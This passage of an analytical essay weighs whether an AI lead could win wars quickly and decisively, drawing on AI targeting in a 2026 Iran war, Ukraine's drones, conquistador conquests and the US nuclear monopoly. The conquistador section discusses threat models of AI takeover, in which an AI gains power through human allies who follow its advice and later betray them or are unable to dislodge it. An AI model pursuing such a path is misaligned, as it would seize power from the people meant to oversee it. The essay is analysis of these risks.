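It is harder to say how much faster AI made the bombing itself. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If he was comparing numbers of targets, American forces could already strike more than 500 in a day without Maven, so the increase was far less than tenfold. The tenfold figure may be closer to the truth for the number of targets a staff of a given size can prepare.

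The pace also fell after the first day. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count reported by Klare. After the first day, the average was roughly 320 a day, a third of the initial rate. The drop suggests that the supply of aircraft, missiles or worthwhile targets mattered more than the speed of finding them, although some decline was inevitable because planners had probably prepared the first day's targets long before. By August the war was draining American military stocks, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains* (Ben Ari, 2026).

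Faster targeting may shorten a campaign by less than expected, because the rest of the campaign still takes time. Suppose choosing and checking targets takes up half of a campaign, and moving forces and carrying out the strikes takes up the other half. If AI makes targeting ten times faster, the campaign takes 55 per cent as long as before. If AI makes it fifty times faster, the campaign still takes 51 per cent as long. Shortening the campaign much further would require faster movement and strikes.

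Human checks can become the next bottleneck, because an army that insists on careful checks will lose some of the speed that AI offers. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Officials blamed old intelligence maps that still showed the building as part of a military base, and told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Defense One argues that Maven moves targets along faster than people can check them. The officials may be right about the cause, but a slower process gives people more time to catch mistakes like an out-of-date map.

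### Iran lost its leader but kept its government

The military damage was extremely one-sided. An Israeli strike killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, on the first day. American forces targeted more than 2,000 command posts and related sites and 1,500 air defence sites. The deadliest Iranian strike on American soldiers, a drone attack in Kuwait, killed six, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. It is not clear that AI had anything to do with Khamenei's death. Klare and CSIS describe American targeting, and neither connects Maven with the Israeli strike.

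The political result was much less impressive. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, although the attack had maimed Mojtaba too. Six months into the war, the government was "under economic siege" but still held power, according to The Straits Times' *After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame* (2026). The question of Iran's nuclear programme remained unresolved.

Iran could also hurt its enemies without winning battles. It borders the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's seaborne oil passes, and could threaten tankers there with mines, drones and missiles. American bombing could destroy many of these weapons, but Iran needed only a few to frighten shipowners and their insurers. Nakhoul and Irish (2026) report in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* that Trump eventually became convinced that more bombing would not change the outcome and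 might provoke attacks on Gulf oil and gas facilities. Maven could have supplied more targets, but a shortage of targets was no longer the problem.

By then he was relying on a naval blockade to force concessions. The blockade has hurt Iran, where consumer prices in July were 88 per cent higher than a year earlier. In October the American ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, said his country was ready for a "long stand-off", according to International Business Times' *The U.S.-Iran War Shows No Signs of Abating* (2026).

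CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran's top security official said on 4 December that the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. The US Navy had turned back 163 ships and had just destroyed a mine-laying drone, the second in a week. The strait was dangerous but not completely closed, and American forces said they had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through it in recent months. Trump said he didn't need a deal or new American strikes, though he thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its own.

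### Does a blockade count as fighting?

The Iran war lasted five weeks if it ended with the ceasefire, but more than nine months if the later hostilities count as part of it. The United States began its blockade on 13 April, six days after the ceasefire, when peace talks failed. It lifted the blockade in June after both presidents signed a memorandum meant to lead to a final agreement. In early July the truce collapsed. American forces bombed Iran again, Iran attacked American bases in neighbouring countries, and on 13 July Trump announced he was restoring the blockade, according to Xinhua's *Iran vows to block U.S. interference in Hormuz management* (2026).

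| Where the count stops | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The first ceasefire | 7 April | 38 days |
| The June memorandum | 17 June | 109 days |
| The end of both the strikes and the blockade | Not reached by 4 December | 279 days so far |

American politicians argued over the same question because the War Powers Act gives a president 60 days to fight without approval from Congress. On 1 May, as that deadline arrived, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", since neither side had fired on the other after 7 April. "I don't know anyone who takes that argument seriously," Representative Jared Huffman said in Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026). Democrats pointed to the blockade, and Senator Kaine's office argued in a letter that the blockade operations themselves amounted to hostilities. American aircraft were bombing Iranian military sites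 again within a week of Trump's letter, and in July he notified Congress that the conflict had resumed, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

Each party stood to gain from its answer, so the legal dispute doesn't settle how a historian should count the war. A blockade that kills few people is not sustained combat, so under the Correlates of War rules the war could be recorded as a short one that ended in April, perhaps followed by a second war in July if that fighting was heavy enough. But a blockade works only if ships believe the navy will use force against them. American forces used force against a ship in late November, as CBS News reports in *U.S. forces disable commercial ship that allegedly tried to breach blockade*. Iran's foreign ministry calls the blockade "an act of military aggression", according to Inquisitr's *Iran says it will use 'all available means' against U.S. blockade* (2026).

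The United States stopped the bombing in 2026 without getting what it wanted and is using the blockade to try to get it. The blockade is therefore part of the same attempt to win, and counting it makes the war's length more useful for judging whether AI can bring victory quickly. The Gulf War of 1991 still counts as quick despite the long containment of Iraq that followed, because the coalition had already freed Kuwait by then. With the blockade included, the 2026 war has already lasted longer than 261 days, the median that past wars implied when it was in its eleventh week.

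The choice of end date matters less for judging whether the war was decisive. Even if it ended on 7 April, the attackers were still demanding nuclear concessions in November. The blockade could yet force Iran to give way, and the result might then be decisive, but the victory would be slow and won mainly by economic pressure.

### Two quicker operations

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists in the first hours. American bombers joined on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later, so the war lasted only 12 days. Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, a claim he repeated in March 2026, according to Briefly's *Trump says Iran war projected to last 4 to 5 weeks*. By then he was fighting Iran again, partly to stop it from building nuclear weapons. If the aim in June 2025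 was to remove that threat for good, the attackers evidently thought eight months later that they had failed.

AI played some part in the June war. The Associated Press reported at the time that Israeli intelligence had used it to sift the data that officers used to choose targets. But Israel had also spent years recruiting agents and had smuggled drones into Iran before the attack. We don't know which targets Israel would have missed without AI, so we can't say whether AI shortened the war.

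The Venezuelan operation was quicker still. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York within hours. "We won the war in Venezuela in one day," Trump wrote in December, in a post that CBS News quotes. The raid removed Maduro but not the government he had led, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Whether it was decisive depends on whether the aim was to remove one man or to change how the country is run. Five years will not have passed until January 2031.

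CSIS cites reports that the Pentagon used Claude through a Palantir system in the Maduro raid, but gives no details of what Claude did. It might have helped to find Maduro or only summarised documents. American forces had spent months gathering intelligence and rehearsing, and they faced a far weaker opponent.

The raid on Caracas and the attack on Iran were eight weeks apart. The same armed forces carried out both and, by these accounts, used the same company's language model, so a difference in AI is unlikely to explain why one operation took a day and the other led to a stalemate. The aims and the countries were different. Seizing one man required control of a few buildings for a few hours, while ending Iran's nuclear programme required either its government's consent or control of its territory. Venezuela also had nothing comparable to Iran's hold over the Strait of Hormuz.

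### Do drones and AI favour attack or defence in Ukraine?

In Iran and Venezuela, a superpower faced a much weaker state. In Ukraine, two large armies have used drones against each other for years, and drones have so far mostly helped whichever side is defending.

Ukraine has used drones in very large numbers. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month in 2023. President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of producing a million drones in 2024, or more than 80,000 a month. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

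Drones make attacking harder because an attacker has to move, while a defender can stay under cover. Tanks and trucks that gather for an assault are visible from the air, often many kilometres behind the front, and cheap explosive drones can hit them before they arrive. Russian infantry have responded by advancing in groups of two or three, which are harder to spot but too small to exploit a breakthrough. A CSIS study from January 2026 found that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced by an average of only 15 to 70 metres a day, which is at most about 25 kilometres a year.

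Drones are not the only thing slowing these attacks; mines, artillery and shortages of trained troops do too. Drones can also help an attacker. In early 2025, Russian drone teams hunted the trucks supplying Ukrainian troops inside Russia's Kursk region, and the loss of supplies contributed to Ukraine's retreat. That June, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by lorry and damaged bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. Drones have made it easier to destroy targets deep in enemy territory, but that does not necessarily make the territory easier to capture.

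AI has contributed less than one might infer from the number of drones, because people steer most of them by remote control. On the drones themselves, AI mainly guides the last stretch of flight when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, in a CSIS report of March 2025, found that such guidance could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so an operator would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. If both armies have this technology, losses rise for the exposed side, which is usually the one advancing. An army that had it alone for a year might find attacking much easier, but neither side in Ukraine has kept such a lead for long.

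*Ghost in the Machine* argues more broadly that wars between machines will be easier to start and harder to finish. Leaders who expect few casualties may use force more readily, but political aims still depend on controlling or persuading people, which takes large numbers of soldiers. The Iran war fits the second part of this argument. The United States brought down Iraq's government in 2003 by sending an army to Baghdad. In 2026 it struck Iran from the air with far better software but sent no army to Tehran, and the government survived. The attackers' decision not to invade is a simpler explanation for the stalemate than any weakness in AI.

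### Weak AI in strong hands

This is thin evidence about AI's effect on the length of wars. The cases are few, and two of them involve the same country. The most useful details are secret, and much of the public information comes from officials who want to look effective or from a company with software to sell. Above all, the United States and Israel were already far stronger than their opponents. They could have bombed Iran heavily without Maven, as the United States bombed Iraq in 2003. Nobody can observe how long the same campaign would have lasted without it. AI may have shortened the bombing by several weeks without affecting the blockade.

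A country can also lead in AI and still have trouble getting it to its own military, as the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier shows. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In 2026 it refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that switching to other models was not easy because classified systems take so much work to integrate.

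Maven's failure to produce a quick victory in the Iranian case does not refute the forecasts of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who expect AI to be decisive. They are writing about AI that would invent new weapons, whereas Maven helped officers use existing ones. The slow, unreliable aircraft of 1910 did not refute forecasts about air power either.

The same reply means that the first day's 1,000 targets are poor evidence for their side too, since faster targeting is not an explosion of new technology. The war does count against the more modest idea that a state could win quickly by using AI to find and kill an enemy's leaders and wreck its command posts. Iran had no comparable AI and no nuclear weapons, and it could still refuse to give in after losing its supreme leader on the first day. A superintelligence would need to do more than speed up that kind of attack. It might have to find nearly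 every hidden launcher and mine-layer, for example, or make it practical to use machines to occupy a country of some 90 million people.

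## How did small European forces conquer so fast?

Spanish forces of a few hundred men overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. They had steel, horses and good timing, but they also relied on large numbers of local people who wanted those empires to fall. The conquests were slower than their reputation suggests. Mexico took more than two years. In Peru, the Spaniards took the capital within a year of their first attack but needed about forty years to gain full control.

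Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, brought these cases into the debate about AI with *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He argued that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly with technology and strategy only somewhat better than its opponents'. He was answering people such as Christiano and Grace, who doubted that anyone could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. If Cortés didn't need that much power, an AI might not either. It might not even need new kinds of weapons, only better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and persuasion.

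Aschenbrenner cites the same three conquerors in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series, to suggest how a superintelligence might overthrow the American government. Hendrycks and colleagues use their comparison with the conquistadors to illustrate an overwhelming advantage, while Kokotajlo uses his comparison to show how much a modest advantage can achieve. Which of these two readings is right depends on how large the conquerors' advantage was.

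### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He hoped to conquer an empire of several million people, and he was acting against the orders of the Spanish governor of Cuba. On the way inland he fought some peoples and allied with others, above all the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months.

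In 1520 the governor sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force about twice the size of Cortés's own. Cortés surprised Narváez, defeated him and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rebelled. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out, losing between 800 and 1,200 of their own men and thousands of Tlaxcalans.

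Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala and gathered a much larger coalition. When he began the final siege in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 small ships for the lake around the city, and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. Even by the lowest estimate, the allies outnumbered the Spaniards by about 80 to 1. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in number. The city surrendered on 13 August, after 79 days.

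### Peru, 1532–1572

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca in November 1532 with fewer than 170 men. Fourie writes in *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?* that the emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his half-brother in a civil war, and that his strongest armies and best generals were far away. Pizarro promised he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting. The economic historian Philip Hoffman writes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* that the Spaniards, without native allies, crushed a bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 men.

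Atahualpa's subjects paid a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold. Pizarro executed him anyway in 1533, then took the capital, Cuzco, with help from local forces. Three years later Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled. His troops wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco for about a year with more than 100,000 men, but 190 Spaniards and their native allies held the city. Manco retreated to the mountains, where an independent Inca state survived until the Spaniards executed its last ruler in 1572.

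Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa alive, and Atahualpa went on giving orders that his officials obeyed. Pizarro gained more this way than the United States and Israel did by killing a ruler in 2026. In Mexico, holding the emperor hostage worked only until the Aztecs stopped obeying him and chose another.

### The Indian Ocean, 1506–1515

The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque instead wanted Portugal to control trade in the Indian Ocean. In 1506 he helped his king plan the capture of strategic ports around it. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, but he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511.

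Afonso had not completed the plan by 1513, contrary to what Kokotajlo says. He did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. His attack on Aden in 1513 failed, so Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea route that carried spices to its competitors.

Portugal's advantage at sea was also larger than Kokotajlo suggests. Its ships carried heavy guns and had hulls strong enough to withstand firing them. Few ships in the region could fight them on equal terms, so the Portuguese could make merchants buy passes for safe travel. They had no comparable advantage inland and mostly stayed near their harbours.

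### Was the Spanish advantage small?

In the Americas, the gap in military technology was very large. The Aztecs fought with blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass that cuts well but shatters against steel. Neither they nor the Incas had horses or iron, or had ever fought cavalry. Most of the weapons that helped the Spaniards had been invented long before, and a Roman army fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages.

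Kokotajlo accepts that the technology made a huge difference in battle, but replies that it would not have looked decisive on paper, since both armies consisted mainly of men on foot with shields and hand weapons. People might similarly underestimate what better drones and cyberweapons would do for an army with more advanced AI. This is a fair warning that military advantages are hard to judge in advance. But this reply shows that a large advantage can look small, not that a small advantage is enough.

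Kokotajlo concludes that the conquistadors had not only better technology but also more experience, which made them better at strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. Spaniards had already conquered several Caribbean islands. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured Moctezuma, while the Incas had not heard of the Aztecs' defeat, so Atahualpa walked into a trap that the Spaniards had used before.

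Kokotajlo acknowledges that an AI would have no experience of taking over the world, though he suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for that experience. An AI's rivals would also know far more than Atahualpa did, and Japan is a better comparison in this respect. The Dutch warned the Japanese government that an American fleet was coming before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. Japan's rulers kept away from the visitors, gave in to some demands, and spent the following decades acquiring Western weapons and industry. The country stayed independent although it was far behind when Perry arrived.

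### Did disease do most of the work?

Critics of Kokotajlo's essay objected that he said very little about disease. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* gives the popular version of their argument, which is that Native Americans had never been exposed to smallpox, measles or flu, and that these diseases killed an estimated 90 per cent of them. If epidemics destroyed the American empires, the conquests are weak evidence of what a small lead in technology can do. One critic suggested that the better lesson for AI would be the danger of engineered pandemics.

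Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, whose opponents in Asia had the same immunity as the Portuguese. He also argued that conquest would be astonishing even if 90 per cent of a region's people had died, because the defenders would still have far outnumbered the invaders. A region with 10,000 times as many people as the invading force would still have 1,000 times as many after such a loss.

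The critic answered that counting potential soldiers overstates how well the survivors could resist. If nine people in ten die, so do most of the commanders, farmers and officials, and the survivors may have nobody to give them orders and little to eat. Armies often fall apart after losing a quarter of their men, so a country that loses 90 per cent of its people could stop functioning as a society and lose nearly all of its power to resist.

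The critic's general point is sound, but neither empire had lost anything like 90 per cent of its people when the Spaniards attacked. That estimate covers deaths over many decades. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only in late 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out. It killed Moctezuma's successor, and the next emperor had little time to establish his authority. But it also killed many of Cortés's allies. The Aztec state was badly damaged but still working, and enough of its warriors survived to defend the city for almost three months.

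The evidence from Peru is less clear. Fourie writes that smallpox and other European diseases reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* reports doubts about whether smallpox could have arrived so early, though an epidemic did kill the previous emperor and help start the civil war. The book adds that disease alone does not explain why the native population failed to recover. The conquest itself prevented recovery, because people fled the fighting and the Spaniards forced survivors to work far from their families.

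Events in Mexico before the smallpox epidemic support both sides. Cortés entered the capital and captured the emperor, but the Aztecs then drove him out and killed a large share of his men. Nobody can know whether his second attempt would have succeeded without the epidemic.

The record elsewhere suggests that disease mattered a great deal. In tropical Africa it favoured the defenders, because malaria and other illnesses killed Europeans. They conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine and much better guns.

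In response to his critics, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might be possible only in "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew this qualification after reading several history books, and wrote in a note on AI Impacts that his original claims were correct. He should probably have kept it for Peru at least. Whatever caused the Inca civil war, Pizarro arrived just as it ended and found many people willing to help him against the winner.

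### The allies who outnumbered the conquerors

The historian Matthew Restall argues that native people did much of the conquering. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of his book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native allies so outnumbered the conquistadors that the conquest was in many respects "a civil war between natives". These allies had their own political aims. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs, not to make Mexico a Spanish colony.

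Restall belongs to the New Conquest History, a school that developed in the 1990s. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* describes how the school's historians use newly studied archives to correct the triumphal tone of Spanish accounts. Conquistadors often wrote to win rewards from the king, so they had good reason to exaggerate their own part and the size of the armies they beat. William Prescott relied heavily on those accounts in his histories, written in the 1840s, which Kokotajlo read after publishing his essay.

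The coalition that captured Tenochtitlan was roughly as large as the army defending it and had better weapons, so this was not a case of a weak side beating a strong one. But Cortés started with 500 men and ended up leading the stronger side, which shows that a would-be conqueror doesn't have to begin with overwhelming power. Kokotajlo imagines a similar path for an AI, in which people who take its advice defeat people who don't, and the AI gradually becomes the real ruler.

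Such a plan needs rivals who are badly divided, and allies who can't get rid of their new partner afterwards. The Spaniards were harder to get rid of because more of them kept coming. Cortés started with about 500 men, gained up to 1,000 from Narváez and then lost 800 to 1,200, which would leave 300 to 700. Since he had about 1,000 at the final siege, several hundred must have arrived in between. Cortés was never cut off from Spain, though Kokotajlo is right that Spain did not put its full strength into the war.

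The Spaniards' treatment of their allies varied. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region. The essay *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that allies received substantial long-term benefits, and that an AI might keep its promises to gain a reputation for honesty. Tlaxcala received special privileges and kept much of its local government, but it still became part of the Spanish empire.

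### The limits of European power

The political scientist Jason Sharman thinks historians have greatly overrated European military power before the Industrial Revolution. Europe's armies changed between 1500 and 1800, as states built larger forces, used more guns and developed new fortifications and tactics. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that expeditions overseas lacked the defining features of this change, and that Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-European states.

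A New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* explains that Europeans sent adventurers and private companies, who knew they had little chance against the main Asian empires. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* reports the book's conclusion that Europeans won large land empires only in the Americas, and mostly small footholds on the coasts of Africa and Asia. HistoryNet also describes Japan and China as too strong for Europeans to challenge on land.

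Hoffman gives technology more credit. He accepts that epidemics and local divisions helped, but doubts that they explain how such small forces beat such large ones. However, he defines "gunpowder technology" so broadly, including swords, armour, training, supply and administration as well as guns, that almost anything that helps an army win counts as evidence for it. Sharman's explanation is too narrow. Deference explains how the Portuguese survived beside the great Asian empires, but not how 167 men captured Atahualpa. The two accounts are fairly compatible if technology helped small forces win battles and local politics decided what they could gain from winning.

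### Counting the failures

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if three such successful conquerors had come from the same small part of the world at the same time by luck. Dozens of others followed them with smaller successes. He also says he had not heard of Afonso until the morning he wrote the essay. He predicted that there would be a third story like those of Cortés and Pizarro, looked for one and found it.

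But someone who looks for a successful conqueror will tend to find one, no matter how many others failed. Simon Park, a scholar of Portuguese history and literature, has recast early European exploration as a story of disasters, according to The Spectator's *The great explorers of the past dismissed as mercenary opportunists*. General histories of the period contain many examples.

| Expedition | Leader and force | Result |
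|---|---|---|
| Calicut, India, 1510 | Fernando Coutinho and Afonso, with a Portuguese fleet | Defenders killed Coutinho and badly wounded Afonso |
| Aden, 1513 | Afonso, with more than 1,000 men | The attackers' ladders broke and they withdrew |
| Florida, 1521 | Juan Ponce de León, with about 200 people | Local warriors fatally wounded him and the colonists left |
| Tunmen, China, 1521 | A small Portuguese fleet | The Chinese navy drove it away |
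| Florida, 1528 | Narváez, with about 300 men on the march inland | Four of them reached Mexico City, eight years later |
| South-eastern North America, 1539–43 | Hernando de Soto, with more than 600 men | De Soto and about half his men died, and they founded no colony |
| Southern Chile, 1550–1604 | Spanish governors and settlers | The Mapuche killed two governors and destroyed the southern towns |
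| Morocco, 1578 | King Sebastian of Portugal, with at least 15,000 men | Sebastian died and the Moroccans destroyed his army |

The failures of Narváez and de Soto are especially informative because both men had the same kinds of weapons as the successful conquerors. De Soto had even been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, and he later seized local chiefs as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa. This got him food and porters, but he could not win an empire this way because no single ruler controlled the region.

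The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture either, and they had time to learn. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had worked as a groom for the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia and knew how Spanish cavalry fought. His forces killed Valdivia in 1553. The Mapuche later built a formidable cavalry of their own, and they remained independent until the late nineteenth century.

Portugal's defeat in Morocco in 1578 was a different kind of failure, since Sebastian's army was not small. It counts against the idea that Europeans had a general military advantage over everyone else. The campaign was one of many that Portugal fought in Morocco. In *A History of Portugal and the Portuguese Empire*, Disney traces them to nobles seeking honour and booty, who could not attack Muslim Granada without Castile's cooperation.

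Kokotajlo's three successes and these eight failures give a success rate of 27 per cent, but that count leaves out other small forces that won. Pedro de Alvarado defeated the main Maya kingdoms of highland Guatemala, Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada conquered the Muisca in what is now Colombia, and Miguel López de Legazpi took Manila. Including them gives six successes in fourteen attempts, or 43 per cent. Kokotajlo later guessed that there were one or two failures for every success, which implies a rate of a third to a half. None of these figures is a real base rate, because nobody has drawn up a full list of attempts and there is no agreed definition of what counts as an attempt.

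Kokotajlo has a better reply to the charge of cherry-picking. The Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, so anyone choosing cases by size would have picked them without knowing that both fell. But these are only two cases, and they are not independent, because Pizarro learned from Cortés.

Cortés also came close to failing. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that the Aztecs could have beaten him if events had gone slightly differently. He attacked with so few men partly because he feared that another European would get there first. The essay suggests that a group of AIs competing with other AIs might likewise attack before it was strong enough, which would give people a chance to defeat it. A government that feared losing its AI lead could also attack too early.

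### How quick and how complete?

The conquests show that a small force can take over a much larger society, which makes it reasonable to worry about an AI that begins with few resources of its own. Estimating how often such attempts succeed would require counting the failures as well.

They also look less impressive on the tests of speed, decisiveness and scope.

| Conquest | Within about 90 days? | Lasting after five years? | Scope |
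|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | No, more than two years | Yes | One empire, while parts of the Maya region held out until 1697 |
| Peru | Only the capture of Atahualpa | Yes, though an Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572 | One empire |
| Malacca | Yes, about a month of fighting | Yes, until the Dutch took it in 1641 | One city-state |
| Indian Ocean ports as a whole | No, about nine years from the plan to Hormuz | Mostly | Ports and sea lanes, but no major Asian empire |

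Malacca is the only conquest in the table that was quick and decisive throughout. Afonso had little more than a thousand men and faced a much larger population that also had guns, so it is good evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that small forces can win against the odds. But Malacca was one rich port, and its sultan escaped and kept fighting from elsewhere.

The slower victories in Mexico and Peru could still be a useful warning. If an AI or a state with an AI lead gained an irreversible hold on power within two years, it would matter little to its rivals that it had missed a 90-day cutoff. The Aztecs arguably lost their best chance to stop Cortés when they let him into their capital, long before the siege.

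None of these conquests came close to world domination. The fall of Tenochtitlan did not affect the Ottoman Empire, China or the other great states of Europe and Asia. Hoffman estimates that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world in 1800, three centuries after Columbus, and 84 per cent in 1914, a figure that includes former colonies such as the United States. Even then, that territory belonged to several powers, which were about to go to war with one another.

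## Did nuclear weapons give anyone a decisive advantage?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, but it did not come close to dominating the world. For most of that time it had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and its leaders did not want another war. Since then, nuclear powers have seldom won concessions by threatening other countries. Nuclear weapons have been far better at protecting the states that own them. Anyone who expects an AI lead to be decisive therefore has to explain what would happen to the nuclear arsenals of the states that fell behind.

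### A monopoly with very few bombs

In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him saying that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The government kept the figures secret for decades. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, and the higher series comes from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

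| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The American nuclear force was even less ready than the official figures suggest. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven complete bombs, none of them assembled. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it took 39 men more than two days to assemble one. Until 1948 only about thirty B-29 bombers could carry them, all from one group in Roswell, New Mexico. The planes would have needed bases in Britain or elsewhere overseas to reach most Soviet targets.

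The crews were not ready either. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, who had just taken over the bomber force, ordered a mock attack on an airfield near Dayton, Ohio, and no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

In September 1945, US air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the United States did not have 123 until 1949 or 466 until 1952. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris 2013) estimates that the country had built about 66,500 nuclear weapons by 2013, almost all of them after it lost its monopoly.

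### What the war plans expected

American planners did not expect these bombs to win a war quickly. The air force's part of Halfmoon, the emergency war plan of May 1948, called for dropping 50 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, which would have used up the official stockpile for that year. The planners assumed the Soviet army would still overrun much of Western Europe. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and could not have stopped the invasion on the ground.

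The next plan, Trojan, called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that, if every bomber got through, the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender, and would not seriously slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe or the Middle East.

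The committee's pessimism seems reasonable, because the Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the Second World War and kept fighting.

### Eastern Europe and Berlin

The monopoly did little to loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe. In September 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb in Byrnes's pocket and gave up nothing important. Over the next three years communists took full control in Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and in February 1948 they seized power in Czechoslovakia.

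In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into the western half of Berlin. President Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The political scientist Paul Avey points out in *Tempting Fate* (2019) that Soviet leaders kept up the blockade for nearly a year even though only the United States had nuclear weapons. The blockade failed because an airlift supplied the city with food and coal.

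The bomb may still have limited what Stalin was willing to risk. Soviet forces harassed the transport planes but did not try to shoot them down, and Soviet tanks stayed out of West Berlin. It is hard to know how much of this restraint was due to the bomb, because Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States so soon after the Second World War. At most, the monopoly helped the United States keep what it already had.

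The bomb's only use in war looks more decisive, though historians still argue over whether the bomb or the Soviet Union's attack did more to make Japan surrender. The Soviet attack came three days after Hiroshima, and Japan announced its surrender six days later. Its defeat was lasting, but it had already lost its navy and most of its empire in almost four years of war before the bomb was used.

### Did the United States lack the means or the will?

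Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would not let any potential enemy build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1950 the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb programme in a week if ordered to.

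Truman's advisers rejected a preventive war in NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950. They argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. They also thought it would fail, because bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender and its armies could still take most of Europe and Asia. Although the Soviet Union could not yet bomb America, it could threaten America's allies with conventional forces.

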